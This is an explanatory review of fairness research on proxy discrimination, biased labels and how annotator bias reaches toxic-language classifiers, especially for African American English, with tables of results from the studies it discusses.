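To find combined proxies, an analyst can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model that makes the decisions, so it can detect the same kinds of pattern. They also warn that a search through many inputs, combinations and subgroups will turn up some apparent proxies by chance.

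### Whether the model uses the proxy

A model may contain enough information to infer race without using that information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it uses location as a substitute for race. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburban, its files reveal just as much about race, but it doesn't use that information to decide where to lend.

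Datta and colleagues count a calculation inside a model as proxy use if it passes two tests. First, its result must be strongly associated with the protected attribute. They measure the association between a result X and an attribute Z as

1 − (H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)) / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Second, the result must influence the decision. They measure influence as the chance that a decision changes when one person's result is replaced with that of another person chosen at random. In the worked example with group deleted, district has an association of 0.36 with group and an influence of 0.5 on selection.

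A test for proxies has to require association in both directions. With enough inputs, someone could predict almost any protected attribute from all of them together, so a one-way test would flag most models. It would also count a zip code as a proxy if one digit revealed the protected attribute, even if the model used only the other digits.

Their method examines the model's internal calculations because its decisions alone may not reveal whether it uses a proxy. In one of their cases, the bank infers race from zip codes but also offers loans to people with little interest in borrowing, so its offers show no overall association with race. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves a related result. If an input is a proxy, there are two decision rules that make the same decision for every real person, although only one depends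 on the protected attribute. The paper's example dataset of German loan applications contains no single women borrowing to buy a car, so a rule that approves car loans for single men makes the same decisions as one that approves them for all single people. Deleting gender would turn the first rule into the second without changing the result for anyone.

Datta and colleagues' software can treat several terms of a sum as one proxy, but it misses cases where many separate parts of a model have a weak influence individually and a strong one together. This limitation matters for large models. Their test also needs full access to the model, and they left deep learning to future work. Even when the test finds proxy use, a person has to decide whether the use is acceptable. For instance, a model trained without gender on a Japanese consumer credit dataset relied on joblessness, which was associated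 with gender but might be defended by a lender as relevant to repayment.

### Proxy or legitimate predictor

An input can be correlated with group and still be a good reason for a decision. Men and women may differ in years of experience because they share childcare unequally, but experience may also make someone better at the job. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, describe an impasse over which differences count as explainable and which as discrimination. Omitted-variable bias makes the two harder to separate, because after the protected attribute is deleted, the weight on experience may combine experience's legitimate effect, β, with part of the effect of group.

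One way to identify proxies is to ask why an input predicts the outcome. As Weerts and colleagues explain, Prince and Schwarcz call an input a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute itself affects the outcome, directly or through something the model cannot observe. For example, membership of a support group for Huntington's disease helps an insurer predict health costs only because it reveals a genetic mutation. The vocabulary of an application letter may be correlated with religion because education affects both, but it predicts qualifications through education, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for religion. In the worked example, district predicts the labels only through group, so it is clearly a proxy.

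Sharma describes a similar definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy if it predicts the target only through its association with a group. Sharma objects that the same input could then be a proxy in one model and not in another, depending on what each model predicts, and that the definition ignores how strongly the input reveals group membership overall. But a test based only on that strength could rule out inputs that lenders treat as acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. Sharma therefore leaves room for expert judgement in setting the threshold.

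Other definitions rely on causal graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) restrict proxies to variables that the protected attribute affects, directly or indirectly, and that someone has chosen to label as proxies. District would qualify if landlords' discrimination had kept B out of the west, but not if some earlier event had determined both a family's group and where it lived, even though the model's scores would be identical. Kilbertus and colleagues find proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy changes the prediction, including through effects on other inputs. For example, a hiring model may give almost no weight to a proxy such as degree subject but a lot to years of programming. If studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, changing a candidate's degree subject would still change the prediction.

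Kusner and colleagues (2017) apply the causal approach to individuals with a criterion called counterfactual fairness. It requires that the prediction for a person would be the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. Deleting the attribute does not guarantee this, because the model can still use district, schooling and experience, all of which might have been different too.

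Critics doubt that such a comparison makes sense. Weerts and colleagues report two objections. The practical one is that nobody can change a person's race and observe the result. The deeper one is that race and sex are social constructs, which cannot be switched while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Defenders reply that an auditor who uses a causal model must at least state exactly which cause they are examining. The result still depends on the causal graph, which two experts may draw differently.

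European courts use a narrower test for direct discrimination, under which a criterion must be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The only people between 60 and 64 who had to pay were men, so the rule discriminated by sex without mentioning it. Most statistical proxies are far too weakly linked to a protected characteristic to meet this test. District in the worked example would not meet it, since a tenth of the people in the east belong to A. Sonna and Grastien conclude that researchers still have no agreed account of when using a proxy becomes discriminatory.

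### When dropping an input improves prediction

A more practical question is whether dropping an input makes the model better at predicting the true outcome. Developers usually assume that more information cannot hurt. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can be false when the label is biased. Let S_X be the best prediction of the label from inputs X, and S_XZ the best prediction when the model also has input Z. Their theorem is equivalent to

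E[(S_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(S_X − Y*)²] = E[Var(S_XZ | X)] − 2E[Cov(S_XZ, Y* | X)].

If the left side is positive, the model predicts the true outcome better without Z. The first term on the right measures how much Z moves the scores of people who are otherwise alike, and the second measures how well those movements track the true outcome. Dropping Z therefore helps if the average covariance is less than half the average variance. This is always the case when Z moves the scores but the movements are unrelated to the true outcome or go in the wrong direction.

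In the worked example, district moves the scores without revealing anything about suitability, so the covariance is zero. The average squared losses are:

| Model's inputs | Gap in average scores | Loss against the labels | Loss against true suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and district | 10 points | 0.2450 | 0.2550 |
| District only | 6.4 points | 0.2459 | 0.2541 |
| Neither | 0 points | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |

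Each deletion makes the model worse at matching the labellers and better at predicting suitability. A developer who can measure only the loss against the labels would keep both inputs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a simpler condition for a single input, Z, with a linear effect on the score. Dropping Z helps if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their main example is a model that judges use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The model trains on arrests, which depend on policing as well as behaviour.

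Two people can have the same number of past arrests even though one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how often people break the law, the person under heavier policing has probably committed fewer offences and is therefore less likely to offend again. That person is still more likely to be arrested again, because the heavy policing continues. A model with neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for that person, but anyone who treats the prediction as a measure of crime will wrongly conclude that the person is more likely to offend.

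The conclusion changes if neighbourhood strongly predicts crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The records included later arrests but not later offences, so the researchers simulated offences under different assumptions. Dropping location improved the AUC for offences when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It made the predictions worse when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

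They also tested the idea on health data with a better measure of the true outcome. The data were synthetic records imitating those of real patients, and the models predicted future medical spending to select people for extra care. One model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

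This comparison removed past spending along with race, sex and age, so it does not show the effect of deleting race alone. The theorem gives no general reason to delete a protected attribute. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs generally improve prediction of both the label and the true outcome if the two differ only by independent random noise. If the label is biased, whether to delete the attribute depends on a covariance with the true outcome. Developers can estimate that covariance only if they obtain the true outcome for at least some people or make assumptions about how the labels arose.

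## Studies that follow bias from annotators to toxic-language classifiers

A toxic-language classifier is a supervised model that scores posts for how hateful, abusive or offensive they are, so that a platform can remove the worst or send them to a moderator. Developers train it on posts that annotators have labelled. Researchers have studied each step of this process, from the annotators' beliefs to the model's scores. Most of their work concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, though many don't use it all the time and some other people also use it.

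These classifiers receive the author's words but not the author's race, and the words of African American English (AAE) are a proxy for race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless AAE equivalent, a score of 95%.

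### Annotators' beliefs and identities

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues tested whether stereotypes about a group affect how people label posts that mention it. They recruited 1,228 US adults and kept the answers of the 857 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. The set included seven posts mentioning each of these groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. The researchers chose posts that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

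Participants also rated a typical member of each group on an eight-point scale. Warmth was the average of their ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence was their rating for intelligence. Participants gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they saw in it, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Perceived warmth had no significant effect. A second measure, which estimates how readily someone uses the hate label after allowing for how hateful each post seems to people in general, showed the same pattern. Participants also disagreed less about how to label posts about groups they considered competent.

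People with a low opinion of a group therefore labelled fewer of the posts about it as hateful. If those labels are mistakes, a classifier trained on them will miss abuse aimed at the group, which is a different problem from flagging the group's own speech too often. But the posts had no agreed correct labels. The researchers also could not assign stereotypes to people at random, so the result is a correlation, and something else about the participants, such as their politics, may explain both their stereotypes and their labels.

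Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured racial prejudice more directly. They asked 641 workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing. The workers also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including a standard scale of resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

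On the anti-Black posts, workers' scores on this scale had a correlation of −0.57 with their ratings of racism, so workers with more racist beliefs tended to see less racism. On the AAE posts, the correlation was only 0.09. The scale therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts. None of the beliefs or identities measured significantly predicted how offensive workers found the AAE posts. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, Black and white workers did not differ significantly either.

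The researchers also ran a larger test with 571 posts and 173 annotators, in which two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The association between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance, and racist beliefs did not significantly predict ratings of racism. The largest political difference was in ratings of AAE posts containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. Conservatives rated these posts as considerably more racist than liberals did.

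*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites this work as showing that annotators with more racist beliefs rate AAE as more toxic. The data point in that direction, but the effect is too small to explain why so many AAE tweets are labelled offensive. Racist beliefs are much more strongly associated with failing to notice racism.

Stereotypes also correlate with labels in other kinds of annotation. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, to label photographs of faces. Each person saw 14 of 56 portraits, guessed the subjects' incomes on a slider from low to high, and rated the subjects on warmth, competence, status and competition, which are standard dimensions of stereotypes. Income guesses correlated with perceived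 status (0.77), competence (0.54) and competition (0.43). The correlation with status is unsurprising, since rating someone's status is nearly the same task as guessing their income. Warmth again had no significant association with the labels.

The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a large effect on the income guesses. The labeller's own ethnicity had no significant effect overall, although it influenced which portraits they gave higher incomes. Neither the labeller's sex nor the subject's affected the guesses. Because labellers from every background held stereotypes, Haliburton and colleagues doubt that recruiting diverse annotators would be enough to remove the bias. The subjects' real incomes were unknown, so the study shows that labels varied with ethnicity but not how wrong they were.

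A much larger dataset also shows only small differences between annotators of different races. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 annotations of online comments about people of colour. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average than annotators of colour. The two groups also responded differently to some kinds of wording, but this explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the wording itself and the average difference between the groups. The researchers' test treats every annotation as independent, although each annotator labelled several comments, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

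### Telling annotators who is speaking

Annotators usually see a tweet without knowing who wrote it. If most of them misread AAE for lack of this information, they could share an error that has little to do with their individual beliefs. Sap and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper with an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They took 1,351 tweets from two widely used datasets and asked workers whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 workers also saw which dialect a computer program had inferred, and 81 saw the author's likely race. The share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets fell in both of these groups:

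| Question | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on the second question. This is the best causal evidence about the annotators, because changing the task changed the labels. But along with information about the author, both groups got instructions saying that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with examples that are harmless in AAE. Some workers may have just followed this advice. Others may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. They did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how much the change would have improved a model's predictions.

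### Dialect in the training data

Both datasets consist of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues released 24,783 tweets in 2017, labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". Antigoni Founta and colleagues released about 100,000 in 2018, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

Sap and colleagues found the AAE tweets with a detector that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. The detector combines the words in tweets with census data on race and ethnicity to estimate the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans.

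In the Davidson dataset, a tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but −0.06 with "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, the correlation was 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Sap and colleagues recalculated these correlations after leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word, repeating this for many words, and almost all the correlations changed little. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word.

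### From labels to predictions

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset, using a small neural network typical of the time. They then measured the false positive rate for each label, which is how often the classifier applied that label to tweets that annotators had labelled differently. For the label "offensive", the Davidson classifier had a false positive rate of 46% on AAE tweets and 9% on tweets in white-aligned English. For "abusive", the Founta classifier's rates were 26% and 4.5%. Errors in the other direction favoured white-aligned English. Of the tweets that annotators had given a label other than "none", the Founta classifier marked 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as "none", but only 4.2% of those in AAE.

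Comparing accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the Davidson classifier agreed with the annotators more often on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%). Yet it wrongly marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. Since it made mistakes on less than 6% of all AAE tweets, annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test as offensive.

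A gap in false positive rates does not prove that the labels are biased. Suppose tweets come in two kinds, 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second are offensive, and annotators label every tweet correctly. A classifier that can only tell the two kinds apart will flag all tweets of the first kind and none of the second. If the first kind makes up 90% of one group's tweets and 10% of another's, the classifier will flag half of the first group's inoffensive tweets and about 1% of the second group's. The gap of 46% against 9% shows that the classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets much more often, but correct labels could produce such a gap if AAE tweets in the dataset really were offensive more often.

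Sap and colleagues then applied both classifiers to two other collections of tweets. In the first, which contained 56 million tweets, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 25% and 11%. The second collection contained 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The Davidson classifier's averages were 20% for tweets by Black authors and 14% for tweets by white authors, and the Founta classifier's were 11% and 7%. The gap by race is smaller than the gap by dialect. This would be expected if the classifiers respond to wording, because Black authors write many of their tweets in standard English.

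Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, carried out a similar test on five datasets: the one that Davidson had helped to create, the Founta dataset, one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, one by Waseem alone, and one by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. The three researchers trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using logistic regression on the words and short phrases in a tweet. They then applied each classifier to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or white Americans. The table shows the share of these tweets that each classifier assigned to selected negative labels.

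| Dataset | Annotators | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
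| Founta | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |

For each of the five datasets, the classifier trained on it flagged Black-aligned tweets more often for at least one kind of abuse. The only significant difference in the other direction was for the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier gave to hardly any tweets from either group. The classifier trained on labels from anti-racism activists predicted sexism twice as often for Black-aligned tweets. If these gaps come from bias in the labels, choosing annotators who oppose racism did not prevent it.

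Perspective, a commercial system, showed weaker signs of the same pattern. In a pilot study for *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues compared its scores with the ratings of different groups of annotators. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of the rest, a difference just short of significance. On AAE posts, the scores more closely matched the ratings of annotators who believed there is one correct way to use English. They also matched white annotators' ratings slightly better than Black annotators' ratings, but this difference was not significant at the usual level.

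### Groups that the posts mention

Classifiers can also make more mistakes on posts about some groups than on posts about others. After their survey of US adults, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues studied all 27,665 Gab posts in the collection from which they had taken the 56 posts. Eighteen trained annotators had labelled the collection, with at least three reading each post.

The researchers measured stereotypes using word vectors rather than by asking these annotators. Word vectors represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers calculated how close each group's name was to words about competence and words about warmth. The vectors came from Wikipedia articles, so the results describe stereotypes in written English and not the opinions of particular annotators.

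Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores for competence or warmth. By majority vote, they also labelled posts about groups with low competence scores as hate speech more often, whereas the adults in the survey had used the hate label less for groups they considered incompetent. Warmth again made no significant difference to the hate labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal, which the data cannot distinguish. One is that the trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The other is that people on Gab did attack these groups more often.

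The researchers then trained three types of classifier on random selections of the posts and tested them on the rest, repeating the process 100 times. All three types produced more false positives for groups with low competence or warmth scores. One classifier, a version of Google's language model BERT, almost always flagged harmless posts that mentioned "bisexual" but rarely flagged those that mentioned "Buddhist". The hateful posts that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern.

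Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that the classifiers reflect social stereotypes. But annotators had used the hate label more often for posts about groups with low competence scores, and this alone could produce more false positives for those groups even if every label was correct. The adults surveyed also did not label the classifiers' training posts, so the work does not trace any person's stereotypes into a model's predictions. The researchers found associations at each step, one of which changes direction between steps.

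### Whether the offensive labels are wrong

The evidence on African American English depends on an assumption about how toxic the tweets actually are. Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their results could partly reflect real differences between the two sets of tweets. Neither team had independent labels to check whether such differences exist.

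The way researchers collected the tweets makes the correlation of 0.42 harder to interpret. Davidson's team searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech, and Founta's team added tweets with such terms to a random sample. Some of the terms are common in AAE, so the searches returned many AAE tweets with words annotators might consider offensive. Other terms, such as "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", also have harmless meanings, and Sap and colleagues found that a simple classifier learned to treat them as signs of an inoffensive tweet. The correlation may therefore come partly from comparing AAE tweets that contain strong language with white-aligned tweets about harmless topics such as baseball.

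Perspective's scores are consistent with this. Their correlation with AAE was 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in the collection of 56 million tweets. In the collection with self-reported race, their correlation with the author being Black was 0.04. Toxic tweets are probably rarer in those two collections, which would also lower the correlations, so keyword sampling may not explain the whole difference.

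Davidson and colleagues tried to control for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The "-a" form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, the Davidson classifier predicted hate speech for 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones, reversing the original gap. It still predicted "offensive" more often for Black-aligned tweets (42%) than for white-aligned ones (35%). The Founta classifier predicted hate speech for over 90% of the tweets in both groups.

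Most gaps shrank in these comparisons, but not all. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the Founta classifier predicted hate speech for 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones, a larger ratio than before. Individual words account for much of the difference between the dialects. The rest may come from other keywords or from more innocuous features of AAE.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of word choice by experiment. They trained BERT classifiers on the Davidson dataset and on the part of the Founta dataset that was still available, and selected about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words. A program then replaced each swear word with a milder word of similar meaning. This table shows how the predictions changed:

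| Classifier | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The researchers changed only the swear words in each tweet, so the experiment shows that those words caused many of the classifiers' decisions. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets that Harris and colleagues checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the result but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements. The classifier also still labeled many reworded tweets "offensive", including one in which the program had changed "dry ass" to "dry butt".

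Harris and colleagues found little sign that AAE grammar made tweets more likely to be marked as offensive. They looked for four types of construction common in AAE: "finna" for "about to", "be" for a habitual action, "ain't", and double negatives. The Davidson classifier marked 28.5% of their full set of 50,000 AAE tweets as offensive, and between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each type of construction.

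This comparison is weaker than the one for swear words, because every tweet in the set was very likely to be in AAE. The tweets without a listed construction may have contained other AAE grammar, and the researchers did not compare any of the tweets with standard English versions. The results show that the listed constructions did not raise a tweet's score relative to other AAE tweets, but AAE grammar as a whole could still raise the scores of all of them.

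*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared how six well-known tools handle African American English expressions and other language, using YouTube and Twitter posts and transcripts of spoken interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and the meaning of each utterance. Unlike the rewording experiment, this analysis relies on correlations, so it could miss differences that the controls do not capture.

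If swear words drive the predictions, whether the labels are wrong depends on what they are meant to measure. Harris and colleagues describe "offensive" in the Davidson dataset as covering any speech with profanity, however harmless. By that definition, annotators were right to label a friendly tweet offensive if it contained a swear word. The label becomes biased when a platform uses it as a stand-in for harm, because harmless swearing is more common in AAE than in white-aligned English. However, Davidson's team had told the crowdworkers to judge the whole tweet in context, whatever words it contained. By that standard, annotators who reacted to the words alone made mistakes, and these mistakes affected tweets in AAE more.

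### Newer classifiers and tests with known answers

This kind of bias also appears in classifiers newer than the small networks of 2019. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. At any cut-off between the extremes, the classifier flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets. The median toxicity score for AAE was about 0.05, so most AAE tweets received low scores and the gap came from a minority with high ones.

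Ghimire calls the flagged tweets false positives, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The audit takes its tweets and their estimated dialects from Blodgett and colleagues, as the 2019 studies did, so it repeats the earlier test on a newer model and has the same weakness. That model was no longer current, because its developers already recommended a successor.

A better test uses pairs of sentences whose meaning determines the correct label. HateCheck, a collection of such sentences that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains hateful and harmless uses of the same words, such as "queer" in an insult and in a statement about fighting for queer rights. Röttger's team tested four classifiers, two of them commercial, on harmless sentences containing slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The classifiers recognised only 18% to 40% of these sentences as harmless,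 although they made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Because the correct labels are known, these errors cannot reflect a real difference in toxicity between groups. The results also suggest that reclaimed slurs may be a bigger problem than profanity in general, a distinction that the rewording experiment on AAE tweets did not examine.

Sabadin and colleagues ran a similar test in eleven languages on five open systems, ranging from a list of keywords to two current multilingual models built for moderation. They measured how well each system separated hateful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar, and compared the results with those of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but none did much better than chance in Arabic or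 in Hindi written with the Roman alphabet. The test did not cover AAE. Harris and colleagues call for a dataset of text by Black speakers of AAE with reliable labels for both dialect and hate speech.

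## Experiments that plant a known bias in the labels

The studies of toxic-language classifiers could not show how many labels were wrong, because nobody had a full set of correct ones. Other researchers avoid this problem by taking an existing dataset, treating its labels as true, and changing a known share of them to the disadvantage of one group. They then train a model on the altered labels and test it against the original ones.

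Researchers also train the same kind of model on the original labels. The planted errors are the only difference between the two models' training, so they must cause any consistent difference in the predictions. Researchers can also vary the number of planted errors to measure how the harm grows as errors increase. A firm's old hiring records allow neither comparison, because they contain a single, unknown amount of prejudice.

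### Flipping labels in seven datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, planted bias in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. Five are tables: Adult (1994 US census data), COMPAS (criminal defendants), Crime (US communities), Folktables (a more recent census survey) and German (loan applicants). The other two contain images: NIH (chest X-rays) and Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions). In every dataset, a positive label means the better result for the person, such as a high income or a disease that doctors notice.

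Ceccon and colleagues flipped 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data. They left the other group's labels and the test data unchanged. They trained logistic regression models on the tabular datasets and neural networks on the image datasets, without giving either the protected attribute. The table shows the gap in true positive rate between the two groups, averaged over ten runs, and the AUC with which a second model predicted the protected attribute from the other inputs.

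| Dataset and attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap, no flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
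| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On Adult, flipping the labels of 20% of the high-earning women raised the gap between the sexes from 0.08 to 0.21. Women make up about a third of that dataset and only 11% of them are labeled high earners, so the flip changed about 0.7% of all training labels. Flipping 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels changed a larger share of the labels in Folktables (about 1%) and COMPAS (about 4%), but neither gap increased significantly. Flipping all of that group's positive labels did not significantly increase either gap.

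The theory predicts this pattern, because a model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the labelling error over both. On Folktables, COMPAS and German, the true positive rate fell for both groups, which kept the gap between them small. On the other datasets, it dropped for the disadvantaged group but stayed fairly stable for the advantaged group.

### Removing proxies and removing people

The datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence. Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a dataset. They removed the input most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the models, and repeated this until the remaining inputs predicted the attribute no better than chance. The planted label flips widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. This change was larger on Adult, where the proxies for sex were initially strong,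 than on Folktables.

A related test removed only the input most correlated with the protected attribute. This greatly reduced the true positive rate gap and the selection gap between married and unmarried people on Adult, but made almost no difference on Folktables. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a model with fewer inputs may miss more of the positive cases in both groups.

Developers often try to make a model fairer by collecting more examples from a neglected group. To test how much a group's representation matters, Ceccon and colleagues removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data and left the labels correct. Most of the gaps hardly changed, even when the whole group was missing. But the gap between the sexes grew from 0.01 to 0.06 on the X-rays and from 0.08 to 0.21 on Adult. Removing every woman from Adult's training data widened the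 gap about as much as mislabelling a fifth of its high-earning women.

They then combined the two problems. With 20% of the group's positive labels flipped, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases than including it did. A model trained without the group's faulty labels applies what it learned from the other group's correct ones. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that hastily adding badly labelled people to a dataset can hurt the group it is meant to help, but they warn developers not to use the results as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. The evidence for such harm is weak, since in five of those six cases the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

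### When an image reveals the group

A medical image has no column for sex or race that a developer could delete, but a model may be able to infer either. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well models could do this for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays, and was about 0.94 for race in chest X-rays.

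The researchers then relabelled a random quarter of one group's positive cases as healthy and trained models to detect disease. When the AUC for the attribute was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group, and the drop was larger when the groups were easier to tell apart.

Suppose two groups of patients are the same size and, in each group, 60% of patients with a certain kind of image are ill. In one group, a quarter of those ill patients are labelled healthy. If the model can identify the group, it learns a score of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for the mislabelled group and 0.6 for the other. At a cut-off of 0.5, it misses the disease only in the mislabelled group. If it can't tell the groups apart, it learns 0.525 for everyone and misses nobody with such an image. With more mislabelling, that shared score would also fall below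 the cut-off, and the model would miss the disease equally in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

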